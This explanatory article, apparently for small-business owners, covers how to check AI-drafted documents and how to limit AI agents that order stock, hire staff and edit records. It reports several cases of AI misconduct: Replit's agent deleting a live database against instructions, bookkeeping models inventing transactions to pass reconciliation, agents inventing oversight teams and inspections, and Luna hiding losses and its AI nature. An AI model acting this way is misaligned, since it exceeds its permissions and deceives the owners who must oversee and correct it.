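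A reviewer has to check a draft against something other than the tool that produced it. In a 2025 case against Walmart, the opposing lawyers couldn't find the cited cases in two legal databases, the federal courts' records system or Google, but did find some of the cases on ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*. A reviewer who had asked ChatGPT whether those cases were real might have approved them.

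Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks works for, offers a free tool for independently looking up American citations one at a time. The tool doesn't show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and finding out whether a later court has overturned the case usually requires a paid subscription. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Every citation may be correct in such a document, so only a lawyer who knows the client's case can catch that kind of error.

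Checking citations may take longer with newer models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that these models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones. A lawyer may recognise a misquotation from a famous decision, but has to open an obscure decision to check the quotation.

### Errors that nobody looks up

An opposing lawyer wants to find mistakes, knows the subject and can look up each citation by its number. The lawyer can also be awarded money for finding false ones. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Judges and their staff check too, and in the Delaware case the court found the false authorities itself.

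Even in court, some errors probably go unnoticed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that people without a lawyer lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A law firm's false citation is therefore less likely to be caught when the other side has no lawyer. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but his database can't show how many false citations courts have missed.

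Invented references can get into scientific papers when nobody has such a strong reason to check them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references from 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. Reviewers judge a paper's argument and may never open its references, although anyone can look them up.

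Most office documents have no references to check. If a builder's quotation leaves out the cost of scaffolding, the customer has no reason to complain. If a job advertisement asks for a certificate that the work doesn't require, good candidates may not apply, and the firm will see only that few people applied. A wrong notice period in a staff handbook may go unnoticed for years, until somebody resigns and checks it.

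A small firm can imitate the opposing lawyer by asking someone who didn't draft an important document to list everything in it that could be wrong. Someone who is asked to sign the document may instead assume that others have already found its faults.

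## Trials of agents that spend money and change records

An agent can order stock, change a booking or delete a customer list without waiting for anyone to read a draft. By the time someone notices a mistake, it has already taken effect, so the firm depends more on limits it set beforehand. The most detailed accounts of such mistakes come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run.

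### A shop with an agent as its manager

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a payment card to an agent they named Luna, and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used email, a phone line, security cameras and the card. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired staff. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that no worker's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

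In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's 13th day, the agent Luna said it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' shifts without asking anyone, but it told the people at Andon Labs when a checkout tool broke. The post also said revenue was growing. Around the same time, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, put the shop's losses at $13,000. Both statements can be true, but an owner who read only Luna's post would not have learned about the loss.

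Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes SFGate's report of its visit, which said the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would leave $2,500 of the $40,000 drop for wages, stock and computing. The shop had few customers, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs from other funds, which would make the true loss larger. Many new shops lose money in their first months, though, and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison.

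Publicity also affects the results, because some visitors come to see the AI and wouldn't visit an ordinary gift shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, which began offering its software for running businesses to outsiders in September. The published mistakes are also the memorable ones. At 30 decisions a day, Luna would have made more than 4,000 by then, and the press has described a couple of dozen errors. As with the chatbot cases, nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports.

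### Orders, shifts and payments

Luna, an AI store manager, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It also kept buying candles. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it picked a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because of a location menu on a website. Each order looked valid to the supplier. An employee who had seen the bathroom would have questioned the order for seat covers, but Luna could place it without an employee's agreement.

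The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Later mistakes with the schedule closed the shop for three days. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to save notes and look them up later. If it doesn't look up the rota, it acts without it, even though the file still exists. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping the rota in ordinary scheduling software, where the staff can see it too.

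Payments failed for a different reason. Customers had to tell Luna by telephone what they wanted to buy. In June two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

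Andon Market lost this sale because its employee wasn't allowed to take payment. Restricting who can take money is normally sensible, but the store gave that power to an agent that could go offline and not to the person at the counter. A price list and permission to use the card reader would have let the employee complete the sale.

Employees also stopped some of Luna's mistakes by ignoring its instructions. One told IEEE Spectrum that Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asking him to remove it. He also sometimes ignored requests to check the stockroom because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. Employees can catch mistakes this way when an agent relies on them to carry out its instructions, but not when it issues refunds or edits bookings itself.

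### Hiring staff and enforcing the rules

Luna advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse people and put off good applicants. An owner might want a say in that decision, since it affects the firm's reputation and perhaps its legal position. She would have to set the rule before the first call, because reading the transcripts afterwards would be too late for applicants who hadn't known.

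Before hiring staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of those late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. The employee also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook and took no further action.

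The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' staff eventually intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the rule but at first recommended only a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member then told it the employee had already received warnings. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that a person carried out the dismissal because Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation.

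Andon Labs described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. But people noticed the problem, asked Luna to look up its rules, supplied the missing history and made the final decision. Their question about the right fit also hinted at an answer, and language models tend to go along with such hints. A reviewer who has steered an agent towards a recommendation can't treat it as an independent opinion.

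Luna may have been running on a newer model by then. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web still names Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The choice of model can therefore affect whether somebody keeps a job. A firm that lets its provider upgrade the agent automatically may suddenly have a stricter or more lenient manager. The replays appear to compare what models recommend once someone has raised the matter, whereas Luna's main failure was not raising it.

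One applicant for the replacement position had changed jobs often, which Luna took as a sign of broad experience. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded them of the previous employee's behaviour, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. The models also recommended hiring the applicant in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one confirmed reference. The applicant couldn't provide one and wasn't hired.

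The reminder changed what the models recommended, but most dropped the precaution as soon as it became inconvenient. The condition worked because people enforced it. Other decisions about staff at Andon Labs' businesses raised similar concerns. Luna and the agent running the company's Stockholm café approved all 26 leave requests they received, and Luna approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law.

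### Anthropic's office shop

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on a smaller trial called Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, an agent named Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old. It chose the products, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

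The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to customers who argued for them. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days. Anthropic also reports that Claudius referred one night to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer.

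For the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models and made several changes to how the shop worked:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.
- It got a system for keeping track of customers and orders, and could set itself reminders.
- It could collect payment before ordering a special item, so the shop didn't have to bear the cost if the customer changed their mind.
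- When someone requested a new product, it had to check prices and delivery times before replying.
- It still couldn't pay suppliers by itself, so a person checked each purchase.

Weeks with a loss became rare. Prices rose and promised delivery times got longer, because they were now more realistic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. That is plausible, but the trial can't isolate their effect. Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools at about the same time, customers had begun to tire of haggling, and there was no second shop without the changes to compare against.

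Anthropic also tried adding a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. It approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than 100. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A firm that buys a second agent to approve the first one's actions will probably have the same problem if both use the same model.

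Better tools didn't make the agents less naive. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the shop's chief executive. A price check can't catch these mistakes, which concern what the law allows and who has authority.

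Anthropic's staff tried to trick the agent more persistently than a florist's customers would. But a florist's agent would deal with strangers, some of whom would have more than amusement to gain from tricking it.

### Mistakes that cost other people time

Mona, the agent that ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, made familiar ordering mistakes. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

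Other mistakes created work for people outside the business. Mona applied to the police for a permit to put tables outside and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. The programmer Willison (2026) objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

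The café's accounts would hardly show these costs. If a supplier's clerk spends 15 minutes fixing a cancelled order, the café pays nothing for her time, so an owner who judges the agent by its effect on profit has little reason to stop it. The owner might find out only when the supplier starts refusing changes or answers genuine emergencies as slowly as false ones. A false document sent to a public authority could do more harm than a delay, and the owner may have to answer for it even if she never saw it.

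### Deleted and altered records

The shops lost stock and money, but an agent with access to a firm's records can do damage that a refund can't repair. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, but isn't a programmer, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The company's service lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

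The agent then told him that the deletion couldn't be undone. He tried to restore the earlier version anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use.

Lemkin's instruction and Replit's later change both aimed to protect the live data. The instruction, like Luna's handbook, worked only if the agent followed it. After the change, an agent that ignored such an instruction would damage only a copy. A dental practice can apply the same principle without a programmer by giving an agent its own account in the booking system, with permission to add appointments but not to delete patient records. If the system offers only full access, the practice will know before connecting the agent that the agent could delete those records.

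A backup limits how much data a deletion can destroy. If the practice takes 40 bookings a day and copies its records every night, it can lose at most about 40 bookings. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and somebody should try restoring it before an emergency. Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed the agent's account of the damage.

Backups are less useful against changes that go unnoticed. Suppose an AI agent alters the notice periods in a letting agency's records and the agency keeps backups for 30 days. If nobody notices for six weeks, every remaining backup contains the altered periods. A log of who changed what, and when, would let the agency find and reverse the changes.

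Agents used by people outside a firm can also change its records. The Next Web mentions one that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list because the booking system allowed it. The gym could have prevented this by letting each customer change only their own entry, which is a sensible limit even if no customer uses an agent.

### A year of bookkeeping

Small bookkeeping errors can grow over time because each month starts from the previous month's balances. In July 2025 the accounting software company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed a year of a real software company's books, month by month. Penrose compared the results with an accountant's. The strongest models were over 95% accurate in the first months, but by the end of the year their balances were off by more than 15%, or around half a million dollars. Other models got stuck and did not finish.

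Some models also got round the checks. When the books didn't match the bank statement, they added unrelated or invented transactions until the two agreed. For example, if the firm pays the £1,480 invoice that an assistant entered as £1,840, its books show £360 less in the bank than the statement does. An agent that has to make the two agree could find the miscopied invoice, or it could enter £360 of income that never existed. The totals would match in both cases, and the manager would see a completed check.

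An owner who looks only at the totals will therefore miss the false income, but she could find it by picking a few entries and asking for the invoice or receipt behind each one. The entries most worth checking are those the agent made last, just before the totals agreed. She should also resolve any discrepancy before the next month, when it will be mixed up with new ones.

Penrose sells accounting software and tested the models on only one company, and the best models it tested date from mid-2025. Current models probably make fewer errors, so the 15% figure describes only those older models. But better accuracy in the first month doesn't guarantee accurate accounts in December, and a two-week trial covers only the early period, when even the older models did well.

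### Which limits worked

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) is the best source on how different controls performed, because it covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and technology companies. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The table combines the report's findings with those from the other trials.

| Control | What it stopped | What got past it |
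|---|---|---|
| A person approves each purchase | An order for MacBooks that an agent had agreed to sell for $5 each | The promise to the customer |
| Another agent approves | More than 100 overgenerous requests | About eight times as many |
| A fixed budget | Losses beyond the money in the account | 1,000 toilet seat covers |
| A compulsory procedure | Underpriced quotes, and a hire without references | Illegal contracts, which no step covered |
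| Later audit | Repetition, if someone acts on the findings | The first mistake |

The MacBook order came from someone who had copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on the office chat system. The agent received only names, so it couldn't tell the impostor from the employee. A person had to complete each purchase, and no order went through. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which an agent tried to license language-processing algorithms on behalf of a vending machine business.

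Requiring approval for purchases doesn't control what an agent promises customers. During a "happy hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped these deals, because no money had left the account. The agent later cancelled the happy hour orders after someone asked whether the business could afford them. A shop dealing with the public might have ended up in a dispute, as Air Canada did over its chatbot's refund rule. A better limit for sales is to have the checkout reject any price below cost, whatever the agent has agreed.

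Which errors a spending limit catches also depends on what it measures. Luna's $100,000 limit capped the total loss but allowed any single purchase within that amount. If a seat cover costs 10 cents, the order for 1,000 comes to $100. A limit of $200 per order would have allowed it, but a rule that flags ten times the usual quantity would have caught it. A new shop has no usual quantities, so somebody would have to check the first orders.

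If an agent makes 40 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, an owner who reviews them all spends an hour and 20 minutes a day on approvals, and is likely to start approving without reading. If she reviews only payments to new suppliers, deletions and letters to authorities, she might have five a day, which takes ten minutes. The other 35 decisions still need limits that don't depend on her review.

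Andon Labs' later audits relied partly on language models. One group of models monitored the agents' messages in real time but received only short stretches, so they often couldn't verify whether a statement was true. Andon Labs also had a model search the full history from time to time, and its staff read almost every conversation with customers. Few small firms could check that closely, but they could compare the agent's records with something it didn't produce, such as the till's log of when the shop opened. That log might have revealed the late arrivals that Luna never recorded.

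Asking an agent about its controls doesn't show that they exist. When Petersson asked one of the vending agents who made sure that prices were fair, it named four members of a pricing team that it said reviewed every change. Neither the team nor the people existed. Another agent summarized a safety inspection that had never taken place and included a link to the full report. An owner can test a limit in a few minutes by telling the agent to break it. For example, the owner can tell it to order something just over its spending limit and check whether the payment goes through.
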